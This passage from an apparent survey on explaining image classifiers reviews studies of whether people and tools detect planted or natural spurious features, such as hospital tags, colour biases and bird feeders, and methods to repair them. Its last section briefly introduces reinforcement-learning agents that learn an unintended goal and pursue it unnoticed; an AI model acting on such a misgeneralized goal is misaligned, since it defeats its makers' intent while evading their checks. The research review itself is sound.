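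Even so, the study weakens the case for treating realism as a goal in itself. Players could see every change in the number of leaves, whereas the closest counterfactual for an image may differ from the original only in invisible noise. Image methods therefore need enough realism to make the change visible, but more than that can remove the examples that would correct a viewer's prior. For example, the realistic flip from (0.2, 0) to (0.6, 0.5) leaves the doctor's probability for the narrowing-only rule at 0.8, while the unrealistic flip to (0.2, 0.4) eliminates both wrong rules.

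## Whether people find a planted bias: controlled studies of image classifiers

The Alien Zoo contained no flaw for players to find. To test whether examples reveal a flaw, researchers need to know the flaw in advance so they can mark people's answers. They therefore plant one by training a classifier on images in which a feature is correlated with one class, and then ask people which features the classifier uses.

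The network might not use a feature planted in the data, so researchers also have to check that changing the feature changes the network's predictions.

### Two abstract animals

For their user study, Sixt and colleagues wrote Two4Two, a program that draws two species of abstract animal, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has eight blocks, four for its spine and four for its legs. The species depends on the position of one pair of legs, which ranges from 0 (moved inwards, like a Peeky's) to 1 (moved outwards, like a Stretchy's). Between 0.48 and 0.52 the two species are equally common, so a network can classify animals in that range more accurately by using other features.

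The researchers planted two biases:

- **Colour:** when the legs were in the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Colour therefore gave information that the legs did not. Outside that range, the colours gradually evened out.
- **Block shape:** clear Peekies mostly had cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly had round ones. In the ambiguous range the shape was random, so it added nothing to what the legs already showed.

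The background colour and the animal's posture had no connection with the species.

To find out what the trained network used, the researchers changed one feature at a time. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of predictions, changing the colour 7.1%, and changing the block shape 3.9%. Bending the body, which should have been irrelevant, flipped almost as many (3.6%). But changing the shape tended to push the score in a consistent direction, while bending pushed it either way at random. So "relevant" is the right answer for shape, but by a much narrower margin than for the legs.

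### What each display revealed

Sixt and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to one of three displays, each with the same number of images:

- **Sorted grid:** fifty images in five columns, ordered by the network's score from "very certain" Peekies to "very certain" Stretchies.
- **Counterfactuals:** rows in which one animal gradually changes as the score rises, drawn by running an invertible network backwards.
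- **Concepts:** sets of images with highlighted regions, each set illustrating a pattern that an algorithm had found in the network's internal activity.

After watching tutorial videos, participants judged whether each of five features was relevant to the system. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written reasons were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, which left 192.

| Feature | Right answer | Correct with grid | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with concepts |
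|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Posture | irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the grid, which needs no explanation method. They helped people recognize the legs and the colour bias, but made people worse at dismissing the background. The researchers had not planned these comparisons by feature, though they corrected for multiple comparisons.

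The grid's weak result for colour fits two smaller tests. In a preliminary study by the same team, 49% of 43 people recognized the colour bias from the grid, no better than guessing. *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier paper on the dataset, reports that 43% of 30 people found a colour bias with a similar display.

The grid's strong result for shape is less impressive than it looks, because round blocks usually accompany outward legs in the data. A grid sorted by score would therefore show round blocks at the Stretchy end even if the network used only the legs. Like typical knees from the two original clinics, a grid can't distinguish a feature the network uses from one that merely accompanies it.

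Counterfactuals can, in principle, reveal a planted bias, but small side effects can mislead people. A separate network measured how much each feature changed along the rows of counterfactual images. The background changed by only 0.045, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour and 0.66 for its legs. Of the 21 people who mentioned the background change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. This happened even though the classifier itself, rather than a separate generator, produced the images.

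Participants' written reasons also show a problem with the fourth premise, that the viewer generalizes correctly. Many expected a relevant feature to hold in every image, so a single blue Stretchy convinced them that colour didn't matter. Most of them missed the colour bias. Other participants noticed a tendency and accepted exceptions. A doctor could make the same mistake with the knee at (0.1, 0.3). It has a visible tag, but the model gives it a score of −0.3 and labels it healthy, so she might conclude that the model ignores tags.

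People using the concept display did worse than guessing on every feature. The highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, so they couldn't show whether its colour, shape or legs mattered. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34), so even a careful viewer could learn little from them about what affected it.

These results probably overstate how well all three displays help people find a bias, because participants had a list of five features, three of which were relevant, and tutorials had taught them to look for such patterns. They also didn't have to decide whether the network *should* use a feature. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

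### When nobody says what to look for

An auditor seldom has a list of possible flaws that includes the real one. Adebayo and colleagues tested how much that matters. Their example of an engineer and a hospital tag inspired the knee classifier. They planted three signals (a small text tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of dogs. Each signal marked one class. For example, one hospital's tag appeared only on the hands of children before puberty.

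They confirmed each model's reliance on the signal with a *spurious score*. They took images without the signal that the model did not assign to the marked class, added the signal, and measured how often the prediction switched to that class. They counted a model as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score stayed below 0.1 for every signal. For the knee classifier, adding a tag of 0.5 to untagged knees raises the classifier's output from n − 1 to n. Since n is never negative, every healthy label switches to arthritis and the spurious score is 1. With a fainter tag of 0.25 and joints spread evenly, only half of the healthy labels switch.

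The researchers then compared explanations of flawed and normal models in three ways:

- **Known signal:** on images with the signal, how closely does the flawed model's explanation match an ideal one that points only to the signal?
- **Cause for concern:** on images without the signal, how closely does the flawed model's explanation resemble a normal model's? If they look alike, nothing warns the auditor.
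- **False alarm:** on images with the signal, how closely does a normal model's explanation resemble the flawed model's? If they look alike, the auditor may suspect a model that ignores the signal.

For heatmaps of hand X-rays with tags, similarity on the first measure was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. The heatmaps did find a visible tag when the image contained one. But false-alarm scores were also fairly high, at 0.51 to 0.68, and every heatmap method did poorly on the blur. On the cause-for-concern measure, three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which the paper classes as weak similarity, so flawed and normal models produced different heatmaps. An auditor who could compare the two might notice the flaw, but auditors usually have only one model, so the difference gives them no warning.

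In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Uninformed: normal model | Uninformed: flawed model | Informed: normal model | Informed: flawed model |
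|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed people who saw concept scores rejected the flawed model. Heatmaps and concept scores lowered the uninformed group's rating from 4 to a neutral 3, so they may have raised some doubt. With influential training images, the median rating was the same for normal and flawed models, whether or not people knew what to look for.

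These ratings could understate how many participants noticed the signal, since people may approve of a model they know to be biased. The study asked participants for a decision, which depends both on whether they noticed the signal and on whether they saw the rule as a departure from the intended one (the fifth premise).

### What carries over to counterfactuals

Adebayo and colleagues tested no methods that generate counterfactuals. The closest one ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, so it explains the prediction with real examples. Like nearest neighbours and any other method that retrieves existing cases, it reveals the tag only if the auditor asks about a tagged image and notices that the top-ranked images have tags too.

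It carries over less well to counterfactuals. Concept scores require the auditor to name the tag, and influential images require her to pick a tagged X-ray. A counterfactual search can start from the untagged knee (0.2, 0) and add the tag, giving (0.2, 0.4), without her suspecting anything beforehand, provided that the search and the generator can produce a tag. People who saw counterfactuals were better at detecting the colour bias, which is some evidence for this advantage.

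The problem with blur probably carries over. A counterfactual might correctly blur the background, but a viewer looking at the dog could easily miss the change.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations might contain the evidence even if people fail to use it. They also criticized the three similarity measures. In a simulated test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, almost as high as perfect heatmaps, which scored 1.0.

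Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a second classifier. They trained 100 image classifiers with a planted artifact and 100 without one, and used explanations from 70 of each to teach the second classifier to tell the two groups apart. The score is its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, so 0.5 means guessing. On two datasets of simple shapes, the scores were 0.72 to 1.00 for heatmaps, 0.68 to 0.89 for influential training examples, and 0.57 to 0.74 for concepts. On one dataset, the second classifier identified flawed models from their heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even for images that had no artifact and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in those heatmaps that a person might use.

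This shows that the explanations differ, but it doesn't really answer the question about unknown signals. The second classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models with the same artifact, each labelled as flawed. An auditor who could train 70 such models would already know what to look for. The result still suggests that some failures in the user studies happened because viewers didn't notice what mattered, as the third premise assumes they will, rather than because the explanations were unfaithful to the model. Nobody has tested whether people would improve with similar training.

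### Why ratings do not measure detection

Few studies plant a flaw in a model and test whether people can find it. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, cite a review in which only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods included any evaluation by users. Much recent work is instead about which counterfactuals people like and whether standard metrics can predict those preferences.

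Metrics for counterfactual explanations predict people's ratings poorly. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) computed seven metrics for 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and had 167 people rate the explanations. Only the metric that measures how much closer the altered case lies to its new class than to any other correlated significantly with the overall ratings. The correlation was 0.31, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation. People preferred small changes to few features for mushrooms, but tended to prefer more varied changes for obesity. Combining metrics did not predict the ratings reliably either.

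Choudhury and colleagues asked 20 people to choose between two ways of turning a rejected loan application into a successful one. They chose the smaller total change 64% of the time, against 50% by chance. After a second study with 41 people, a model that included each person's view of which changes were difficult or unacceptable predicted 84% of choices. These results are useful to someone who wants a loan, but they measure which advice people would rather follow, not whether people can find a bias in the model.

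The rating questions are similarly limited because none has a right answer that depends on a flaw in the model. Liedeker and colleagues asked whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses 206 people's ratings of qualities such as feasibility, trust and fairness.

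In an audit, a person might give better ratings to the wrong examples. Suppose the doctor rates two counterfactuals for the healthy knee (0.2, 0). One narrows the joint severely, (1, 0), and the other only adds a tag, (0.2, 0.4). She would probably find the first more plausible and more satisfying, because a narrowed joint is a good reason to diagnose arthritis. A metric that predicted her ratings perfectly would favour this counterfactual, although it does not reveal the flaw.

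Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, found that ratings and detection moved in opposite directions. Their model used tables rather than images and followed a blatant rule, predicting that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everybody else would pass. Each of 83 participants saw eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and where the model came from. Another also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and three similar past candidates.

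People who saw everything were more satisfied with the explanation than the other groups, and they trusted the model more than the group with the least information did. They also followed 89% of its wrong predictions, compared with 75% in the other groups. Yet complaints about race or gender were most common in the group with the least information, at 43%. Nobody stated the rule completely.

The similar candidates were accurate examples, but the researchers deliberately labelled them with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions. Most Black men in the data had passed, so the examples helped hide that the model predicted all of them would fail. Since the third group also saw charts, the study can't show how much the examples contributed, but it does show why an auditor should insist on seeing the model's output for every example.

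### Confirming a suspected flaw and discovering an unsuspected one

The studies so far mix confirming a suspected flaw with discovering an unsuspected one, which is much harder. An auditor who already suspects a feature can change it and count how many predictions flip, but otherwise something must first draw her attention to the feature.

Generated images are well suited to confirming a bias that researchers already suspect. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes classifiers for effusion (fluid around the lungs), trained with a planted link between the condition and the X-ray's view. The link was set at ten different strengths. When the researchers generated versions of the test images with a different view, the share of predictions that changed rose with the strength of the link. With random alterations, the share stayed flat, so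 the classifiers were responding to the view rather than to editing in general. No human viewer had to notice anything, but the researchers had to choose the view as the feature to test.

#### An AI agent as the auditor

Discovery takes a source of hypotheses, and an AI agent can supply them. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent called SAIA and tested it on 130 models with planted biases. One model, for instance, detected birds but gave them a lower score when there was no beach in the background. The agent works in a loop:

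1. It looks at images with high scores and proposes a feature that the model may rely on.
2. It generates and edits images to test the idea, then writes down a conclusion.
3. It generates new images of the object with and without the feature, and checks whether the scores differ as the conclusion predicts.
4. If they don't, it revises the conclusion and starts again.

SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores better after each round of checking, and better than conclusions from earlier methods without such checks. SAIA did worse on biases that run against stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds to men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model behind the agent is itself biased toward stereotypes, which resembles belief projection in people.

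The agent also tends to stop too early. SAIA found both attributes in 80% of cases when a model required them together, but in only 20% when either was enough. There were only five models of each type, but the 20% result is a concern for audits. If a classifier diagnosed arthritis from either a narrowed joint or a clear tag, the agent might find the joint, confirm it and never look for the tag. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, so current models might well do better.

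In two widely used models, SAIA found dependencies that its developers believe nobody had reported. CLIP, which matches images with text, relied on classrooms to recognize teachers. YOLOv8, an object detector that the researchers tested for autonomous driving, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The agent does not determine whether such a dependency is a flaw, so a person has to decide. That person might reasonably object to a self-driving car that is worse at detecting pedestrians away from crosswalks.

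*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses synthesized prototypes instead. Its program searches for words that make a diffusion model draw images that score high for a class, and a language model then writes a report on what the images have in common. In a user study, 100 crowdworkers judged how the images resembled regions highlighted by heatmaps. This tested whether the images make sense to people, but not whether people would find a bias with them.

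#### Judging the label instead of naming the bias

A person may not have to identify the biased feature. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), a teacher sees an image and its counterfactual and judges only whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it hasn't, the program adds the counterfactual to the training data with its original label and retrains the classifier. Delzer and Bender give an example of such a false counterfactual from a smile classifier, in which the mouth stays the same while a watermark becomes more opaque.

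This is a much easier question for the doctor. When the healthy knee (0.2, 0) becomes (0.36, 0.32), she might wrongly attribute the new prediction to the slightly narrower joint. But she can still see that the knee is healthy, so she rejects the counterfactual and the classifier learns from the correction. If she accepts only a small share of the counterfactuals, she can also tell that the classifier is following the wrong rule, even if she can't say what that rule is.

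The method raised accuracy from 51.3% to 79.6% on faces where a copyright tag was strongly correlated with smiling, averaged equally over smiling and serious faces with and without the tag. In that test the teacher was another network, trained on data without the correlation. A human teacher also improved a classifier, but only on a simple dataset of light and dark squares, where the right answer is easy to see. Random answers ruined the same classifier, so the benefit came from the teacher's judgement, not just from extra training images.

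The method still depends on how the counterfactuals are made. With the SCE generator, accuracy on the squares rose from 51.1% to 94.5%, while with ACE it did not rise. On images of tissue from different hospitals, SCE raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, but DiME lowered it to 48.4%. A generator that always narrows the joint when it adds a tag would turn (0.2, 0) into (0.6, 0.6). The doctor would correctly judge that this knee is arthritic and accept the counterfactual, and the classifier would go on using the tag.

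## Spurious features found in working image classifiers

When no bias has been planted in a classifier, nobody knows in advance what its flaws are, so an apparent flaw in a classifier already in use needs some other confirmation. DeGrave's *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024) describes several flaws in medical classifiers that were found without generated examples. One group compared a skin-cancer classifier's output before and after marking the skin with surgical ink, and found that it relied partly on the ink. Others compared subgroups of patients and found that classifiers for collapsed lungs relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. Such tests only work if somebody already suspects the ink or the drain, and generated examples might prompt that suspicion.

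### An audit of five dermatology classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five classifiers on telling melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two came from smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm reproduces a famous academic classifier, and ModelDerm 2018 is an early version of one that regulators later approved for use in Europe. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition. None of the five performed satisfactorily on 282 images that could not have been in their training data.

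For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on 20,260 dermoscopic images (close-ups taken through a magnifying instrument) and another on 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator is a GAN that receives an image and a target range for the classifier's score, then redraws the image. Training rewards it for three things:

- The classifier's score for the new image falls in the target range.
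- A discriminator can't tell the new image from real ones.
- Redrawing the new image with the original score recovers the original image.

An earlier version of this method compared each new image only with real images that had the target score. In the knee data from the two original clinics, all such images on the arthritic side have both a narrowed joint and a tag, so the discriminator would push the generator to change both, even if the classifier used only one. DeGrave and colleagues reduced this pressure by comparing new images with real images of every kind. Some pressure remains because a healthy knee with a tag would still look unlike anything in the data.

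The generators turned each starting image into a "benign" and a "malignant" version. The researchers kept 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical starting images for which both versions got the intended prediction from every classifier and looked free of artifacts. Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently, without knowing which version was which. They said which image looked more like melanoma and described every difference in their own words, without a list of candidate features like the one given to the participants who judged abstract animals. After each dermatologist had done 100 pairs, the researchers turned the descriptions into a menu to save time, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.

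| What differed | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| Atypical pigment network | towards melanoma for three classifiers on dermoscopic images |
| More hair on the surrounding skin | usually towards benign on dermoscopic images |
| More prominent skin grooves | towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| Pinker image | towards benign for DeepDerm, towards melanoma for Scanoma |
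| Darker surrounding skin | towards melanoma on clinical images |

Dermatologists also use the first two features. A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and both kinds of image. The classifiers had therefore partly learned the intended concept, much as the knee model's score rises with the joint. ModelDerm's exception occurred on a type of image absent from its training data.

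The other four features are harder to judge. DeGrave and colleagues found no literature showing that dermatologists commonly use such features of the surrounding skin, but some of them could carry medical information. Hair may indicate where on the body a lesion is, and skin grooves may reflect age or exposure to the sun. The researchers consider reliance on colour balance almost certainly undesirable, since colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting. Darker surrounding skin could mean a darker skin tone or a darker photograph. Relying on either would be worrying, and the generators can't separate the two. SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin, showed this difference most often.

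### Checking the audit

Colour is easy to edit without a generator, so the researchers tested its effect directly. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded how each classifier's output changed. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the audit had suggested. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1.

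No existing tool could add skin grooves or a pigment network without altering something else, so the evidence for skin texture depends on the generators and is weaker than the evidence for colour. Retrained generators changed the same features, but they could all share the same error. The audit also had no classifiers with known targets on which to test its generators, as the later melanoma audit by Rahman and colleagues had.

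A feature could have a large effect on the score and still rarely appear in the dermatologists' notes, because the change is subtle or few lesions have the feature. Some features may be impossible for anyone to name. DeGrave's dissertation gives the example of networks that can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find hard. A follow-up study found visible features that helped with this task, but they explained only part of the networks' accuracy.

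The dermatologists agreed most often with Scanoma about which image of a pair looked more malignant, although other classifiers made more accurate predictions. A classifier can change its score in the right direction for sensible reasons and still be inaccurate because its threshold is in the wrong place or it gives too much weight to something else. Scanoma labelled one harmless lesion as melanoma, and the generated pair suggested that the smoothness of the surrounding skin had contributed to the mistake.

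### Judging features inside an ImageNet classifier

Asking experts to describe hundreds of pairs would be slow for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked crowdworkers to judge units inside a network instead. They used an adversarially trained network, because its units tend to respond to patterns that people recognize. For each class, they ranked the 2,048 units in the second-to-last layer by

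importance = (average activation on images the network assigns to the class) × (the unit's weight in the class score)

and kept the top five. The same formula would expose the hospital tag. If the arthritic knees in the training data have joints spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the joint's importance is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The tag's is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it ranks first.

Five workers judged whether each unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. They saw the five images that activated the unit most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies of the images altered to activate it even more. Workers judged five units for each of 232 classes, and in 160 of these 1,160 cases a majority judged the feature spurious. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious feature, such as fingers for "band aid". Three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt) had five.

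Five images is a small sample, and the sentences that most activated BERT's units had suggested different patterns in different datasets. Singla and Feizi therefore took the 65 most-activating images from the class for each spurious unit, and asked workers to compare the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 units, most workers saw the same feature in both groups. This supports the labels within one class of one dataset, which was enough for the next step.

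To test whether ordinary networks use these features, the researchers added mild noise to the relevant regions of the photographs and measured the loss of accuracy. One standard network recognized drakes (male ducks) 95.4% of the time, but that score doesn't show which features it used. Noise on a spurious region, such as the water, cut its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a part of the bird cut it by at most 4.6.

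Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss signals that have no particular place in the image, such as a person's gender or race. It would probably also miss the colour balance that influenced the dermatology classifiers. Workers looking at heatmaps of knees could point to a tag in the corner, but a heatmap can't single out the exposure of the whole image.

### Photographs of the feature without the object

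Noise on the water shows that a network uses the water, but not that water without a duck would be enough for the label "drake". *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls a spurious feature *harmful* if it is enough by itself to produce the label. The knee model's tag is harmful because a perfectly healthy joint with a tag at 0.5 scores 0 + 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, which counts as arthritis. If the score were n + 0.5t − 1, the model would still use the tag, but a perfectly healthy joint with a fully opaque tag would score −0.5, too low to count as arthritis.

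Neuhaus and colleagues looked for harmful features in all 1,000 classes:

1. They took the training images of one class and found the combinations of units whose contributions to the class score varied most from image to image.
2. For each of the top 128 combinations, they started from a plain grey image and changed it to increase that combination's contribution.
3. They kept the ten resulting pictures that the network most confidently assigned to the class.
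4. A person marked a combination as spurious if its picture mainly showed something other than the class object, and the most-activating training images and their heatmaps agreed.

The labelling took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes. The picture for "hummingbird" showed a bird feeder and no bird. A feeder is visible in 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds.

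The researchers then searched a collection of 9 million photographs, and in some cases Flickr, for images that contained the feature but not the object. Four networks, three of them ordinary, labelled feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. They even labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a class for bees.

This evidence is unusually direct because the photographs are real, so no generator could have caused the error, and anyone can see that the label is wrong. It also shows that a synthesized prototype can be a good source of suspicions, even if people need photographs to confirm them.

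To compare networks, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. They measured the probability that a network gives a real member of the class a higher class score than a photograph with only the spurious feature. A network that ignored the feature should score close to 1. ConvNeXt-L, a standard network, scored 0.803 when trained on ImageNet alone and 0.910 when first trained on a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, some of which were spurious features such as bird feeders. The researchers only used photographs that at least two of their four networks had misclassified, so the scores can rank networks but don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

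The method would miss the hospital tag in the original knee data. Every arthritic knee there has a tag at exactly 0.5, so the tag's contribution never varies within the class and step 1 finds nothing. Singla and Feizi's ranking doesn't have this problem because it uses averages, but it can miss features that appear in only some images of a class. Neuhaus and colleagues report that it missed the bird feeder.

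### Giving one classifier's counterfactual to another

Suitable photographs don't always exist. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, generate a counterfactual for one classifier and check whether it also changes the output of others. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them, draws the pictures. The program changes the code in the direction that lowers the first classifier's output fastest, until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. It then gives the reconstructed original and the altered image to a second classifier and computes

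relative change = (change in the second classifier's output) / (change in the first classifier's output)

A value near 1 means the edit shifted both classifiers' outputs equally, 0 means it did not affect the second classifier's output, and a negative value means it shifted the two outputs in opposite directions.

For example, moving the healthy knee from (0.2, 0) to (0.36, 0.32) raises the model's score by 0.8. The tag detector's score t rises by 0.32 and the joint detector's score n by 0.16. Divided by the change in the model's score, these are relative changes of 0.4 and 0.2. The doctor learns that the edit affected the tag more than the joint, without having to spot the tag in the image.

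Cohen and colleagues applied this to classifiers for 40 attributes of faces. In two cases, correlations in the training labels would have been a misleading guide to how the classifiers were related. "Male" and "big nose" often went together in the labels, but a counterfactual for one hardly affected the other. The outputs for "pointy nose" and "smiling" changed together, although their labels were only weakly related. As a check, they added 0.3 times the output of an eyebrow classifier to a smile classifier. On the face they show, the relative change between smiling and arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97.

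The measure also tracked how well attempts to remove a bias worked. A waterbird classifier that relied on backgrounds had a relative change of 0.35 with a water detector. One training method designed to prevent this reliance reduced the relative change to 0.25 and greatly improved the classifier's predictions. Another method raised it to 0.42 and made the predictions slightly worse.

The outputs of two classifiers can also change together because both classifiers rely on the same spurious feature. If an engineer had trained the "joint detector" on X-rays from the two original clinics, it might detect tags instead of the joint, and the doctor would wrongly conclude that the model had responded to the joint. This is a serious concern for the face classifiers because they are identical except for their last layer. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several detectors for each attribute, trained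 on different data. They also warn that the autoencoder may be unable to draw some features, and any of these that are spurious would go undetected.

### Repair as a test of the explanation

If an explanation correctly identifies the cause of a classifier's errors, removing that cause should reduce the errors. Neuhaus and colleagues tested this on the features they had found. Their method, SpuFix, subtracts any positive contribution of a spurious combination from the class score and needs no retraining. The network they had used to find the features improved from 0.630 to 0.763 on their measure, while its accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Other networks needed an approximate match for each combination and improved less. For example, ConvNeXt-L rose from 0.803 to 0.819.

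Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), the method of Bender and colleagues in which a teacher judges counterfactuals, repairs a classifier by retraining it:

1. For each training image, a program generates a counterfactual that flips the classifier's prediction.
2. The teacher sorts the counterfactuals into true and false ones.
3. The program adds each false counterfactual to the training data with the original label. The paper's text says to add true ones as well, with their new label, but its pseudocode leaves them out.
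4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged dataset.
5. The program generates counterfactuals for separate validation images and records the share that the teacher accepts, called *feedback accuracy*.
6. The cycle repeats a set number of times, and the engineer keeps the version with the highest feedback accuracy.

Ordinary validation accuracy can't do the job of step 5, because validation images usually contain the same spurious correlation as the training images.

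With the knee classifier, the doctor rejects (0.36, 0.32), the first counterfactual for (0.2, 0), so it is added to the training data as healthy. Retraining might change the score to n + t − 0.75, which labels that knee correctly. The next counterfactual, (0.475, 0.275), is also healthy, so she rejects it too. If retraining then changes the score to n − 0.5, the next counterfactual is (0.5, 0), which she accepts because that knee is arthritic.

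Bender and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. The table shows average group accuracy, which weights each combination of class and spurious feature equally. The middle column shows the best result from five other repair methods.

| Task | Spurious feature | Original | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | **94.5%** |
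| Smiling or serious face | copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | **79.6%** |
| Blond hair or not | sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | **79.1%** |
| Cancer in tissue | hospital | 55.3% | **81.3%** | 78.7% |
| Type of ovarian follicle | size of the follicle | 65.9% | 79.8% | **83.9%** |

The researchers created or strengthened the correlation in the first four datasets and left a natural one unchanged only in the follicle dataset. A follicle's type depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but "growing" follicles are usually larger than "early" ones. Of the 1,507 images, 776 show small early follicles and 459 show large growing ones, so a classifier that used only size would be right 82% of the time. Its average group accuracy would be 50%, because it would get every large early follicle and every small growing one wrong.

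CFKD's counterfactuals changed the follicle's size for the original classifier and the inner cells for the repaired one. The researchers had already noticed the problem with size in a preliminary analysis, so the result shows that counterfactuals can help correct a natural flaw, but not that they would have led anyone to discover it.

### Who the teacher was

The results in the table come from the automatic teacher, the network trained without the artificial correlation. Anyone who had such a network could use it in place of the flawed one. The other repair methods had an advantage too, because the researchers specified which images contained the spurious feature. The table shows how well repair can work when the teacher is reliable, but gives little evidence of how well a person would teach.

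Only one test, on the squares, used a human teacher. It had a weaker correlation and a single round of retraining. The network teacher improved the classifier most. The human also improved it, as did another automatic teacher that checked whether the changes fell inside the relevant part of the image. Random answers reduced the classifier to guessing. Follicles or tissue samples would be a much harder test of a human teacher, because the relevant change may be small.

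### Which counterfactuals repaired anything

Bender and colleagues also replaced their own counterfactual method, SCE, with three others. FastDiME is a faster version of DiME. The table shows the change in average group accuracy, in percentage points.

| Counterfactual method | Squares | Smiling | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0 | +28.0 | 0 |
| DiME | 0 | +10.7 | −6.9 |
| FastDiME | +37.0 | +9.2 | −4.5 |
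| SCE | +43.4 | +28.2 | +23.4 |

ACE did almost as well as SCE on faces but achieved nothing on squares. This is probably because ACE penalizes the total change in pixels, which suits a small copyright tag but not a background that fills most of the image. An auditor who used only ACE could therefore find the flaw in one classifier and miss an equally serious one in another.

A successful repair is good evidence that the counterfactuals contained the spurious feature, but some of the gain may come from other features. CFKD also improved classifiers whose training data had no planted correlation, which Bender and colleagues attribute to other, unidentified spurious features. It still worked when the correlation was perfect and the data contained no counterexamples, as in the two original knee clinics. Repair is possible in that case only if the generator can produce an image of a healthy knee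 with a tag.

In a reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other repair methods on small datasets with very strong correlations. Explanation-based methods generally did better than the rest, and CFKD was the most consistent. Both researchers had helped develop CFKD, so the result is not independent confirmation.

The other methods are hard to use when the flaw is still unknown, because all four need labels marking which images contain the spurious feature. People can rarely supply these by hand. Delzer and Bender tried to get them with SpRAy, a program that groups images by the similarity of their heatmaps, but it worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small. Small groups also made it hard to choose between repaired models. If a validation set contains only two or three healthy knees with tags, a single lucky prediction can decide which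 model looks best.

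## Agents that learned the wrong goal

An agent that follows the wrong rule can act on it skilfully for hundreds of steps, whereas a classifier that does so just gives a wrong label. Such agents usually come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. If two goals earn the same reward in training, the agent may learn the one its makers didn't intend, and nobody will notice until it meets a situation where the two goals call for different actions.

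### The coin and the end of the level

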